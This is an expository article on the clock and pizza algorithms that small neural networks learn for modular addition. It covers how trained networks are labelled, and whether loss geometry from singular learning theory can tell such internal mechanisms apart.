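# Clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition as a test of whether loss geometry can tell mechanisms apart

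## Modular addition networks and the question they are used to test

Modular addition adds two whole numbers, divides the sum by a fixed number p, and keeps the remainder. On a clock face, p = 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, or 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Small neural networks learn the task to perfect accuracy, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that the networks do so by at least two different algorithms. Both place the numbers on a circle. The clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles, while the pizza algorithm averages their points and finds the direction of the average.

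Clock and pizza networks can be used to test an idea from singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory that Sumio Watanabe developed for a class of models that includes neural networks. The idea is that the shape of the loss around a trained network (how its error changes as its parameters change slightly) reflects the algorithm inside it. If so, it should be possible to tell clock networks from pizza networks by measuring that shape alone.

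### The task and the network

Experimenters usually choose a prime for p. The inputs are all p² pairs (a, b) of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, which is 3,481 pairs for p = 59 and 12,769 for p = 113. Each of the p possible answers is correct for exactly p pairs. Zhong and colleagues trained on a random 80% of the pairs for p = 59 and kept the rest for validation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 113.

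Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with one layer and about 227,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers. It receives three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. An embedding table turns each symbol into a learned vector of 128 numbers, and a second learned vector marks the symbol's position. The input doesn't encode the fact that 8 comes after 7, so any order among the embedded numbers, circular or otherwise, comes from training.

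The next step is attention, the only step that can bring information about a and b together at one position. Each of the four attention heads assigns weights to the positions in the sequence and sends a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions to the position of the equals sign. In a standard transformer the weights depend on a and b, so attention multiplies one function of the input by another, which an ordinary layer of neurons cannot do directly. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with constant attention weights instead of learned ones, so that the layer only sums its inputs.

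The mixture then passes through 512 hidden neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Two further matrices convert the neurons' outputs into p logits, one score for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

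Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the training pairs. A network that spread its probability evenly over 113 answers would have a loss of about 4.7. The trained network of Nanda and colleagues had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The loss never reaches zero, because softmax with finite logits never gives an answer a probability of one. The optimiser also shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Because of this weight decay, a parameter that does nothing to lower the loss gradually approaches zero.

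### Memorising, generalising and grokking

Networks with equally low training loss can have learned different things. A memorising solution stores a separate answer for each training pair, while a generalising solution computes the sum by a rule that also covers unseen pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a small addition table, where both solutions fit the training data but only the rule fills in the rest of the table. The networks of Nanda and colleagues found the two solutions one after the other. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low and climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed jump is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how far the predictions relied on the final mechanism. They found that the generalising solution had been forming since about pass 1,400, long before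 test accuracy rose, and that the jump came when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar explanation, in which memorising and generalising circuits compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one.

### The loss landscape

With the training data fixed, the loss depends only on the parameters. One can picture it as the height of a landscape over a space with one dimension per parameter, here about 227,000. Training moves the parameters downhill in this landscape, and the trained network is the low point where they stop.

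Classical statistics assumes that the loss around a minimum is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that this fails for realistic models because a whole curve or surface of parameter settings can compute the same function. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged, so a layer of 512 neurons has 512! equivalent arrangements. These arrangements are separate points, but other changes trace out continuous paths. One can multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor without changing the output. Where two matrices multiply with nothing in between, as they do inside an attention head, one can also insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them. The low-loss region around a trained network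 is therefore more like a long valley than a bowl, a picture that *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) also draws from singular learning theory.

Swapping neurons doesn't change the overall size of the weights, but rescaling does, so training with weight decay favours some points along the valley over others. The cross-entropy by itself is still flat along the valley.

Every network with the same architecture has these symmetries, whatever it computes, so they cannot help tell algorithms apart. *From Global to Local* (2025) distinguishes them from a more informative kind of flatness, which appears only in certain regions of parameter space or only for certain data. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the loss. If an algorithm affects the loss geometry, the effect should appear in local features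 like this one, or in how steeply the loss rises in the directions that are not flat.

### Three kinds of sameness

Two networks can be "the same" in three senses, and much of the argument about clocks and pizzas depends on keeping them apart.

Two networks may give the same top answer, meaning that for every pair (a, b) their largest logit is at the same position. All networks with perfect accuracy on the full table are the same in this sense. This is a weak condition, because the networks can still differ in how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the others.

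Two networks may have the same logits. For p = 59, this means they agree on 59³ = 205,379 numbers, apart from a constant added to all the logits for each input, which softmax ignores. Such networks assign identical probabilities and have identical losses.

Or they may carry out the same internal computation, meaning that they compute the same intermediate quantities and combine them in the same way, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the neurons.

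Clock and pizza networks give the same top answers but different logits. Zhong and colleagues found that the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Someone with access to all the logits could therefore often tell the two apart without examining the loss geometry. Because the loss is a function of the logits, a difference in its shape might come from the different outputs rather than the different inner workings.

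Lžičař's *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) works out a cleaner case, in which two systems produce exactly the same probabilities by different mechanisms. One system stores an independent list of logits for each pair of inputs, and the other uses a single rule for all pairs. Lžičař counts the independent small changes to the predictions that each mechanism permits. The lookup table permits p²(p − 1) and the shared rule p − 1, or 100 and 4 when p = 5. Geometry separated the two mechanisms only because Lžičař had specified beforehand what each could vary. When Lžičař let all the parameters of an ordinary trained network vary freely, the count at p = 5 was 100, and it was already 100 at random initialisation.

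Outputs can also give no information about mechanism. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs a network with feedback loops and a simple one-way chain whose outputs at a chosen delay have identical probability distributions, so no number of input-output trials can distinguish them. Recordings from one internal unit distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Measuring loss geometry is also a form of internal access, since it requires changing the parameters and measuring how the loss changes.

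Researchers disagree about whether clock and pizza networks differ in their internal computation. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that both implement the same algorithm.

### The claim under test

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) proposes a correspondence between patterns in the data, the geometry of the loss, the stages of learning, and the organisation of the computation inside the model. Modular addition isolates the link between loss geometry and internal computation, because the full table of sums is the same for every network and the data can stay fixed while the computation varies. If the two correspond, networks that use different algorithms for this task should also differ in loss geometry.

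The best mathematical support for the idea that loss geometry can tell mechanisms apart comes from work on Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer program. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) let each entry of a machine's code be misread with some probability, which turns the discrete set of programs into a continuous space with a loss defined on it. They show that the derivatives of a closely related function at a given program are determined by which misreadings make the output wrong, and on which inputs. Two noisy Turing mach programs with identical predictions can therefore have different local geometry, but the theorem does not imply that any two algorithms in a trained transformer must differ in this way. The literature on neural networks is more tentative. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) says only that loss geometry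 "may be deeply related" to how models compute, and it lists open questions about the measurements. The main candidate for a measurement is the local learning coefficient, a single number for how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss tolerance is lowered.

Modular addition suits the test because the networks are small enough to train by the hundred and an experimenter can run every possible input, so accuracy is exact rather than estimated from a sample. Much of the mechanism is also known independently of any geometric measurement. Nanda and colleagues traced their network's answers to five frequencies. Deleting any one of them raised the loss substantially, while deleting all other frequencies slightly lowered it. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a write-up from a 2023 hackathon, describes a natural control in which the addition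 table is replaced with a random symmetric one, so that a network of the same design can only memorise.

The same write-up describes the drawbacks. The theory behind the learning coefficient assumes that the amount of data grows without limit, but modular addition has a finite table with one fixed answer per entry. The task is also unusually symmetric, so results may not carry over to messier problems. The reverse-engineering is incomplete too. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings, and the others remain largely unexplained.

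A positive result would be useful because current methods require researchers to understand a mechanism before they can measure it. Nanda and colleagues could track the generalising mechanism during training only after they had worked it out by hand, and they noted that larger models would require measures not tied to one task. A geometric measure requires only the parameters, the data and the loss. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) explain that testing alone cannot provide assurance of AI safety, because two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their outputs differently and then behave differently in new situations. A working geometric measure could reveal that two models with the same test results differ internally, though it would not by itself identify either mechanism. Clock and pizza networks are a demanding test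 because both get every sum right, so the measure cannot succeed merely by detecting which network generalises.

An experimenter trains many clock networks and many pizza networks of the same design, with similar losses and similar numbers of frequencies, and measures the loss geometry of each one without using its label. Loss geometry distinguishes the two mechanisms if the clock and pizza values form separate groups with little overlap, and if this result holds for new random seeds and other primes. It fails to do so if the groups overlap heavily even when the measure separates memorising networks from generalising ones, and so evidently works on this task.

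Results that fall between these are harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues obtained their standard pizza network by making attention constant, so a difference in loss geometry between that network and an ordinary transformer might reflect the change in architecture rather than the algorithm. Finding no difference is also ambiguous. Two landscapes with different shapes can have the same value of a single summary number, in which case the number is too coarse, but geometry may still correspond to mechanism. And if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that there is only one algorithm, finding no difference is the correct result.

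## How the clock and the pizza compute a sum

Clock and pizza networks start and finish in the same way. Both have a circular embedding, in which the learned vector for a number a contains the coordinates cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), which place a at the angle w_k a on a circle. Here w_k = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go around the circle in their usual order. With p = 59 and k = 17, each step from a to a + 1 covers 17/59 of a full turn, so the order looks scrambled, but every number still has its own point. In the final step, both algorithms compute the logit for each possible answer c by taking the dot product of a two-dimensional vector, computed from a and b, with the fixed vector (cos(w_k c), sin(w_k c)). The algorithms differ in how they compute the vector that depends on a and b.

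### The clock: adding angles

The clock computes the point at angle w_k(a + b). Nanda and colleagues, who called the method Fourier multiplication, found that their network combined the embedding coordinates according to the identities for the sum of two angles. If u stands for the angle w_k a and v for the angle w_k b, the identities are:

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

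Every term on the right is a function of a times a function of b, so the network has to multiply. The remaining step is linear, because cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants in the output weights. The logit for c is

cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c) = cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

This equals 1 when c is the correct remainder and is smaller for every other answer, sometimes only slightly. With p = 113 and k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 of the 113 steps in a full turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990. Adding the logits of several frequencies therefore makes the total for the right answer much larger than the others.

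A few frequencies are enough to pick out the correct sum. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proves that the number required grows only with the logarithm of p in a network that adds cosines at randomly drawn frequencies. For p = 59, the theorem implies that four frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer's logit, which is 4, exceeds every other logit by more than 0.4.

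Attention can supply the products because its weights depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that the weight each head puts on a is close to 0.5 plus a multiple of the difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b. Suppose the wave is a cosine, the multiple is γ, and the head also passes on the cosine coordinate of each embedding. The weight on b is one minus the weight on a, so the head's output is

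½[cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b)] + γ[cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)]².

Expanding the square gives the term −2γ cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b), which is one of the required products. Later weights have to cancel the unwanted terms.

In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, which is the standard example of a clock, only two of the four heads worked like this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The products from the other two heads cancelled, and together those heads strengthened the embeddings. The network also used frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so the products at those frequencies must have come almost entirely from the hidden ReLU neurons rather than from attention.

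The evidence that this network computes clock logits is strong. Its output weights consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the hidden neurons' activity. A weighted sum of five clock formulas explained 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with that sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% did not improve its predictions. Removing the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer equal probability.

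The network matches the clock less closely away from the points that represent whole numbers. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, fed the same network intermediate points and measured how its output changed. An exact clock multiplies complex numbers, which turns a tiny circle of inputs into another circle. The trained network typically turned it into an ellipse about two to two and a half times as long as wide. In some regions it also reversed the direction around the circle, as a mirror would. At k = 14 these regions lay along the pairs whose two numbers sit on opposite sides of the number circle, which the pizza algorithm handles poorly.

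### The pizza: averaging points

If attention is constant, the attention layer can only add the two embeddings, or equivalently average them. The average of two points on the circle is

cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2)).

The bracket is a point on the circle at half the angle the network needs. The factor in front sets the average's distance from the centre, and a negative factor moves the average to the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have averages on one line through the centre. Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm after the regions closest to each line, which look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

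To identify the line, the network must treat opposite directions as the same. Doubling the angle does this, because opposite directions are half a turn apart and doubling makes that a full turn. Doubling also converts the half-angle w_k(a + b)/2 into w_k(a + b), the angle that the output weights require.

The pizza doubles the angle with absolute values. Call the half-angle t and the coordinates of the average x and y. Then

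|x| − |y| = |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · (|cos t| − |sin t|).

Zhong and colleagues pointed out that |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The reason is that cos 2t is exactly (|cos t| − |sin t|) times (|cos t| + |sin t|), and the second bracket always lies between 1 and about 1.41. The two curves never differ by more than 0.17. So |x| − |y| is roughly the length of the average times cos(w_k(a + b)), and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The dot product with (cos(w_k c), sin(w_k c)) then yields the pizza logit:

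|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

This is the clock logit multiplied by the length of the average.

Two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The calculation above needs four absolute values per circle, and therefore eight neurons. Trained networks use more. Zhong and colleagues analyzed the weights of one simple pizza network and found 44 neurons used for its first circle. The combined output of these neurons closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2), a cosine of the doubled angle with a constant shift.

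Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how so many neurons cooperate. Each neuron responds to a wave cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ), where φ is the neuron's phase. Its output weights form another wave, cos(w_k c + 2φ), with twice the phase. The phases spread almost evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over one full turn of φ:

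∫ ReLU[cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

Each neuron contributes something like one rectangle under the curve. The integral works because ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|. As φ makes one turn, x completes one cycle and the output wave completes two, so their product averages to zero. The |x| part also repeats twice per turn, so its product with the output wave does not average to zero. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined in detail, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. Of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and 78 of those also showed the phase doubling clearly at all their main frequencies.

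### Where the multiplication comes from

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms by the nonlinear operation each requires, multiplication for the clock and absolute value for the pizza. They reasoned that networks will tend towards the clock when attention plays a large part and towards the pizza when the ordinary layers dominate. But after several tries they also trained a network with ordinary attention, eight times as wide as their standard one, that met their criteria for a pizza.

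The absolute value is not essential. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that a two-layer network trained with ReLU still answers perfectly when many other functions replace ReLU after training, as long as the replacement has an even part, a component that gives the same output for x and −x. The even part of ReLU is |x|/2. Squaring is also even, and it doubles the angle exactly, since cos² t − sin² t = cos 2t. But the square of a sum contains a product, (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². Applying an even function to sums is therefore a kind of multiplication, and the two operations are less distinct than the summary suggests.

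A ReLU layer can produce clock logits without attention. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a sufficiently wide layer adds correctly if each neuron responds to a wave in a and a wave in b with independent random phases, and the phase of its output wave is the sum of those two phases. In a pizza network both inputs share one phase, so the same factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| weakens every neuron at a given frequency. Independent phases shift the difference inside this cosine by a different amount in each neuron, so the factor averages to a constant over many neurons, leaving a term proportional to cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

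This construction requires separate input weights for a and b. Zhong and colleagues trained such networks, which place the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. The networks' correct logits generally depended little on a − b. After single circles were isolated, the logits looked similar but not identical to the clock's. Most of the networks did not have circular embeddings, so the proof describes a possible solution but not necessarily the one training finds.

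### Pairs on opposite sides of the circle

The pizza algorithm fails when a and b lie at opposite points on the circle, because their average is then the centre, which has no direction. No two points are exactly opposite when p is odd, but some pairs come close. For p = 59 and k = 1, the pizza factor is |cos(π(a − b)/59)|. This is about 0.99 for (10, 12), whose average lies near the edge of the circle, and about 0.03 for (10, 40), which are almost opposite. For (10, 40), the correct answer, 50, still has the largest logit, but its lead over every other answer is about 37 times smaller than the correct answer's lead for (10, 12). With such a small lead, small errors elsewhere in the network can make it choose a wrong answer.

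At k = 2 every angle doubles, so two nearly opposite points become neighbours. The factor for (10, 40) rises to more than 0.99. Other pairs become weak instead:

| Pair | Correct answer | Pizza factor at k = 1 | Pizza factor at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 12) | 22 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| (10, 25) | 35 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| (10, 40) | 50 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

A pizza network therefore uses several circles in parallel to separate the right answer from near misses, as a clock does. It also needs them because each circle is unreliable for certain differences a − b. The main pizza network of Zhong and colleagues had three important circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. By the formula, these are weakest for numbers that are 26, 10 and 2 apart respectively, so no pair of numbers is the weakest case for all three.

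Zhong and colleagues found a second remedy, which they called accompanying pizzas. Alongside a circle of frequency k, the network keeps a fainter circle of frequency 2k. The average of two points on this extra circle is

cos(w_k(a − b)) · (cos(w_k(a + b)), sin(w_k(a + b))).

It already contains the full angle, so no absolute value is needed. The output weights read it at frequency k with a minus sign, which gives the logit −cos(w_k(a − b)) · cos(w_k(a + b − c)). For the nearly opposite pair (10, 40) at k = 1, the first factor is close to +1, which raises the right answer's logit where the main circle contributes little. For (10, 12) it is −0.98, which lowers the right answer's logit, so the extra circle must be weaker than the main one. At a quarter of the main circle's strength, for example, it would raise the total factor for (10, 40) from 0.03 to 0.28 and lower the factor for (10, 12)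 from 0.99 to 0.75.

### Isolating the circles

To test the two formulas, Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with constant attention, Model A, with a standard transformer, Model B. Model A uses the pizza algorithm and Model B uses the clock, although one sentence of their paper swaps the labels. Their procedure, called circle isolation, begins with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the embedding vectors vary most. In both networks these directions came in pairs, and each pair contained one circle. Zhong and colleagues then deleted everything from the embedding except one or more chosen circles, left the other weights alone, and ran the network on all the sums.

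With a single circle, Model A answered 32.8% of the sums correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy did not vary with a − b. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B reached 100%. The paper gives 99.7% for Model A's three main circles in two other places without explaining the discrepancy, so the exact gap between the models is uncertain.

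For each isolated circle of Model A, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in all 59³ logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The clock's figure is weak evidence for a clock because the two formulas share the factor cos(w_k(a + b − c)). Even if the logits followed the pizza formula exactly, a fitted clock formula would explain about 81% of their variance. The pizza formula's fit is better evidence because it leaves almost none of the variance unexplained.

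Model B matched its formula less closely. With one circle isolated, its correct logits varied with a + b, whereas an exact clock would give every correct answer the same logit. Zhong and colleagues conjectured that the network adds the angles almost exactly and that the variation comes from the final step, which is imperfect when only one circle is left.

The accompanying pizzas also fit their formula, which explained 97% to 98% of the variance, but they contributed little to accuracy. On their own they got 16.7% of the sums right, and deleting them from the finished Model A reduced its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. In a network trained for only 600 passes through the data, deleting one of their circles reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues suggested that these extra circles form early to cover the weak pairs and that weight decay later shrinks them.

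### The same answers with different confidence

An exact clock network gives the correct answer the same logit for every pair of inputs, while in an exact pizza network that logit varies with a − b. If Model A's three main circles had equal weight and followed the pizza formula exactly, the correct logit would be 3 for any number added to itself, 1.21 for (10, 12) and 0.91 for (10, 40). A clock with the same frequencies would give 3 in all three cases. The clock's loss would be spread evenly over all pairs, while the pizza's would come mostly from the pairs with the lowest correct logits.

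Real pizza networks can come much closer to the clock's logits than the pizza formula suggests. Yip and colleagues trained networks with constant attention and compared the logits of one of them with both formulas. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the complete logits, and the pizza formula explained 86%. When they kept only the part of the logits that comes from the absolute-value half of ReLU, the pizza formula fit better, explaining 99% of the variance compared with 85% for the clock. The network was doubling angles as a pizza does, but a second component largely evened out the logits.

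That component has the same form as an accompanying pizza. In about 84% of the neurons across their networks, the second-strongest frequency was double the main one, and it added a term proportional to −cos(w_k(a − b)) · cos(w_k(a + b − c)). This is consistent with the 99% that Zhong and colleagues measured for the pizza formula, because isolating a main circle removes its companion. Training differences may also matter, since Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2 and Yip and colleagues used 0.01, and weaker weight decay would leave more of the extra circles in place. Clock-like logits therefore do not prove that a network multiplies in its attention layer, which makes networks harder to label and is one reason to doubt that the clock and the pizza are two separate algorithms.

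### Solutions without circles

Many accurate networks fit neither description because their embeddings do not form circles. Zhong and colleagues found some that arranged the numbers along a line and others that arranged them along a looping curve in three dimensions. Circular embeddings appeared in about a third of the accurate transformers with one layer, but in only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

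*Clustering and Alignment* (Muşat, 2024) studied networks small enough to show one alternative directly. They added numbers modulo 17 with constant attention, and their embeddings had only two dimensions, so each network had room for at most one circle. Some networks arranged the numbers in a circle, and the sums of their embeddings lay along lines through the centre with slice-shaped regions around them, as in the pizza. Most arranged the numbers in a grid. In a regular grid, pairs with the same answer have embedding sums that land on or near the same spot, so the later layers only have to draw a boundary around each cluster.

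Stronger weight decay made circles more common. At the lowest of four settings none of 100 networks formed a circle, and at the highest 18 did. The circular networks generalised better, averaging 60% validation accuracy at the highest setting against 47% for the rest. Muşat's explanation is that weight decay keeps the hidden neurons' weights and biases small, so their boundaries pass close to the centre. Such neurons separate directions well, which favours an arrangement where the direction of the sum gives the answer.

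## How trained networks are labelled, and whether the labels name two algorithms

Testing whether loss geometry separates clocks from pizzas requires knowing which networks are which. Working out the mechanisms of hundreds of networks by hand would take too long, so Zhong and colleagues devised two scores that a program can compute for any network. They based the scores on differences between Model A, the constant-attention transformer used as the standard pizza, and Model B, the ordinary transformer used as the standard clock. If the scores often mislabel networks, even a perfect geometric measure will appear to fail. Since 2025, another group has argued that the labels do not correspond to two different algorithms.

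### Gradient symmetricity

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two input embeddings. If Q_abc is the logit for answer c on the inputs a and b, and E_a and E_b are the embeddings, the score is

s = average over triples (a, b, c) of sim(∂Q_abc/∂E_a, ∂Q_abc/∂E_b).

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. Zhong and colleagues averaged over 100 randomly chosen triples. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B scored 33.36%.

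A network that uses only the sum E_a + E_b must score exactly 100%, because a small change to either embedding changes the sum in the same way. Model A is nearly such a network, but it also has a skip connection that carries the second number's embedding past the attention layer and adds it again, which probably explains the missing 0.63%. The high score is therefore partly due to the architecture.

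For an exact clock with one circle, the gradient with respect to E_a points at the angle w_k(c − b), and the gradient with respect to E_b points at w_k(c − a). Their cosine similarity is cos(w_k(a − b)), which is 1 when a = b and close to −1 when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. The average over all triples is zero, and it stays zero with more circles. By this score, Model B is about a third of the way from an exact clock to a network that only adds its embeddings.

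### Distance irrelevance

Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs. If L(a, b) is the logit of the correct answer for the pair (a, b), and std is the standard deviation, the score is

q = [average over d of std of L(a, b) among pairs with b − a = d] / [std of L(a, b) among all pairs].

In an exact pizza, all pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so q is 0. If the difference has no influence, the correct logits vary as much among pairs with the same difference as they do overall, and q is close to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. The difference between the inputs accounts for at most 1 − q² of the variance in the correct logits, which is 97% for Model A and 28% for Model B. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks.

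Distance irrelevance is undefined for an exact clock. The correct logit is the same for every pair, so both standard deviations are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. A high value in a real network means only that its correct logits vary for some reason other than a − b, such as, possibly, imperfect training.

Neither score, then, gives positive evidence of a clock. This fits the rule that Zhong and colleagues used when the scores conflicted, in which low distance irrelevance identifies a pizza and high gradient symmetricity rules out a clock. A network that scores high on both has no clear label. The constant-attention network that Yip and colleagues analyzed, whose logits followed the clock formula closely even though it doubled angles like a pizza, might well be one of these. Networks rarely scored low on both, as gradient symmetricity was almost always close to 1 when distance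 irrelevance was low.

### The sweep over attention and width

Zhong and colleagues used the two scores to find out when training produces each type. They introduced an attention rate α, which replaces the learned attention weights M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where every entry of J is 1. At α = 1 the network is an ordinary transformer, and at α = 0 attention is constant. They trained one set of one-layer transformers at width 128 (the length of the embedding vectors) with α drawn at random between 0 and 1. In another set they also varied the width, from 32 to 512. They discarded the few runs that did not reach 100% validation accuracy after 20,000 passes through the training data.

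They then removed every network whose embeddings were not circular. Their test measures how closely the embeddings follow a wave of a single frequency along each of the four directions in which they vary most. To pass, a network had to average at least 99.5% of a perfect match across those directions. Only 34.31% of the accurate one-layer networks passed, so the two labels apply to a minority of them.

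Among the circular networks of width 128, low attention rates gave pizzas and high rates gave clocks. The rate at which pizzas changed to clocks rose with width, and the boundary between them was nearly a straight line. Zhong and colleagues suggested that widening a network makes its ordinary layers more capable but helps attention less, since each attention weight is still a single number. They followed this trend to width 1,024 to get their pizza with ordinary attention. That network had a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. The change from pizza to clock also appeared when they replaced ReLU with a smoother function, gave the two input positions separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input.

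It is less clear that the boundary separates two distinct kinds of network. Zhong and colleagues call the transition sharp in their introduction, but later describe it as continuous and suggest that some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. They drew the boundary by logistic regression, which fits a dividing line whether or not there is a gap between the groups. Their cutoff for distance irrelevance was 0.6, but they put the usual upper end of the pizza range at 0.4, so the label for a network that scores 0.5 depends on which threshold is used. The label can also change during training. One transformer with ordinary attention showed a pizza-like pattern early on and gradually lost it.

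Some of the networks discarded for failing the circularity test may have been ordinary clocks or pizzas. McCracken and colleagues plotted pairs of embedding directions from a network trained modulo 91. Two directions with the same frequency gave a circle, and two with different frequencies gave a looping curve like those that had puzzled Zhong and colleagues. The difference in frequency explains the curves, but it does not explain why networks failed the test, because the test scores each direction separately and pure waves of any frequency get the maximum score. A network that fails must have at least one direction that is not a pure wave. This could happen when two circles are almost equally large, since the method for finding the directions may then return mixtures of the two.

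### One wave per input

The case against two algorithms began with the hidden neurons. McCracken and colleagues studied the number that each first-layer neuron receives before ReLU is applied, and fitted it with the formula

cos(w_k a + φ_L) + cos(w_k b + φ_R),

where φ_L and φ_R are the neuron's phases for the left and right inputs. They call a neuron that follows this formula a simple neuron. The formula adds a wave in a to a wave in b and never multiplies them. In a clock, attention should already have done the multiplication, so the neurons should receive waves in a + b.

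The simple-neuron model fitted the first layer well in constant-attention transformers, ordinary transformers and plain networks without attention. McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each design at each of four hidden-layer sizes, from 512 to 16,384 neurons, and the fit improved as the hidden layer grew. In a separate experiment, they replaced the neurons' inputs with the fitted waves. The networks still answered every sum correctly across a large part of a grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten random seeds at each setting. Deeper transformers were an exception, because fitting neurons after the first layer often required an additional wave in a + b.

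They used these fits to derive a single description of all the networks, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem says that one can recover a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers that share no factors. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency still narrows down the answer.

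Suppose p = 59 and the correct sum is 50. On the circle with frequency 15, neighbouring points represent numbers that are 4 apart, because 15 × 4 = 60, one more than a full turn. The highest scores on this circle go to 50, then to 46 and 54, then to 42 and 58. On the circle with frequency 17, neighbours are 7 apart, so the highest scores go to 50, then to 43 and 57, then to 36 and 5. Only 50 is near the top of both lists, and adding the scores puts it ahead.

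The number of frequencies in trained networks fits this description, growing roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in both types of transformer, over moduli from 7 to about 4,000. The evidence on which frequencies networks learn is mixed. For modulus 66 (2 × 3 × 11), McCracken and colleagues found that every architecture was biased toward frequencies that share a factor with the modulus, as the exact theorem would suggest. But they found no such bias in 100,000 plain networks trained modulo 91 (7 × 13).

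Even if the description is correct, it does not settle whether clocks and pizzas are the same algorithm, because it explains how a network combines the results from several frequencies, while the clock and the pizza differ in how they get the result for each frequency. McCracken and colleagues accept this. They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard method for searching a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they say that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. They also place their result at the first of David Marr's three levels of analysis in cognitive science, which describes what problem a system solves; the other two describe how it solves the problem and what physical parts it uses. Two networks can match at the first level and still use different algorithms.

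### Disc or torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a group that includes most of the same researchers, made the stronger claim that both types of transformer implement the same algorithm. They based this claim on a theorem about simple neurons in a network that uses one embedding table for both inputs.

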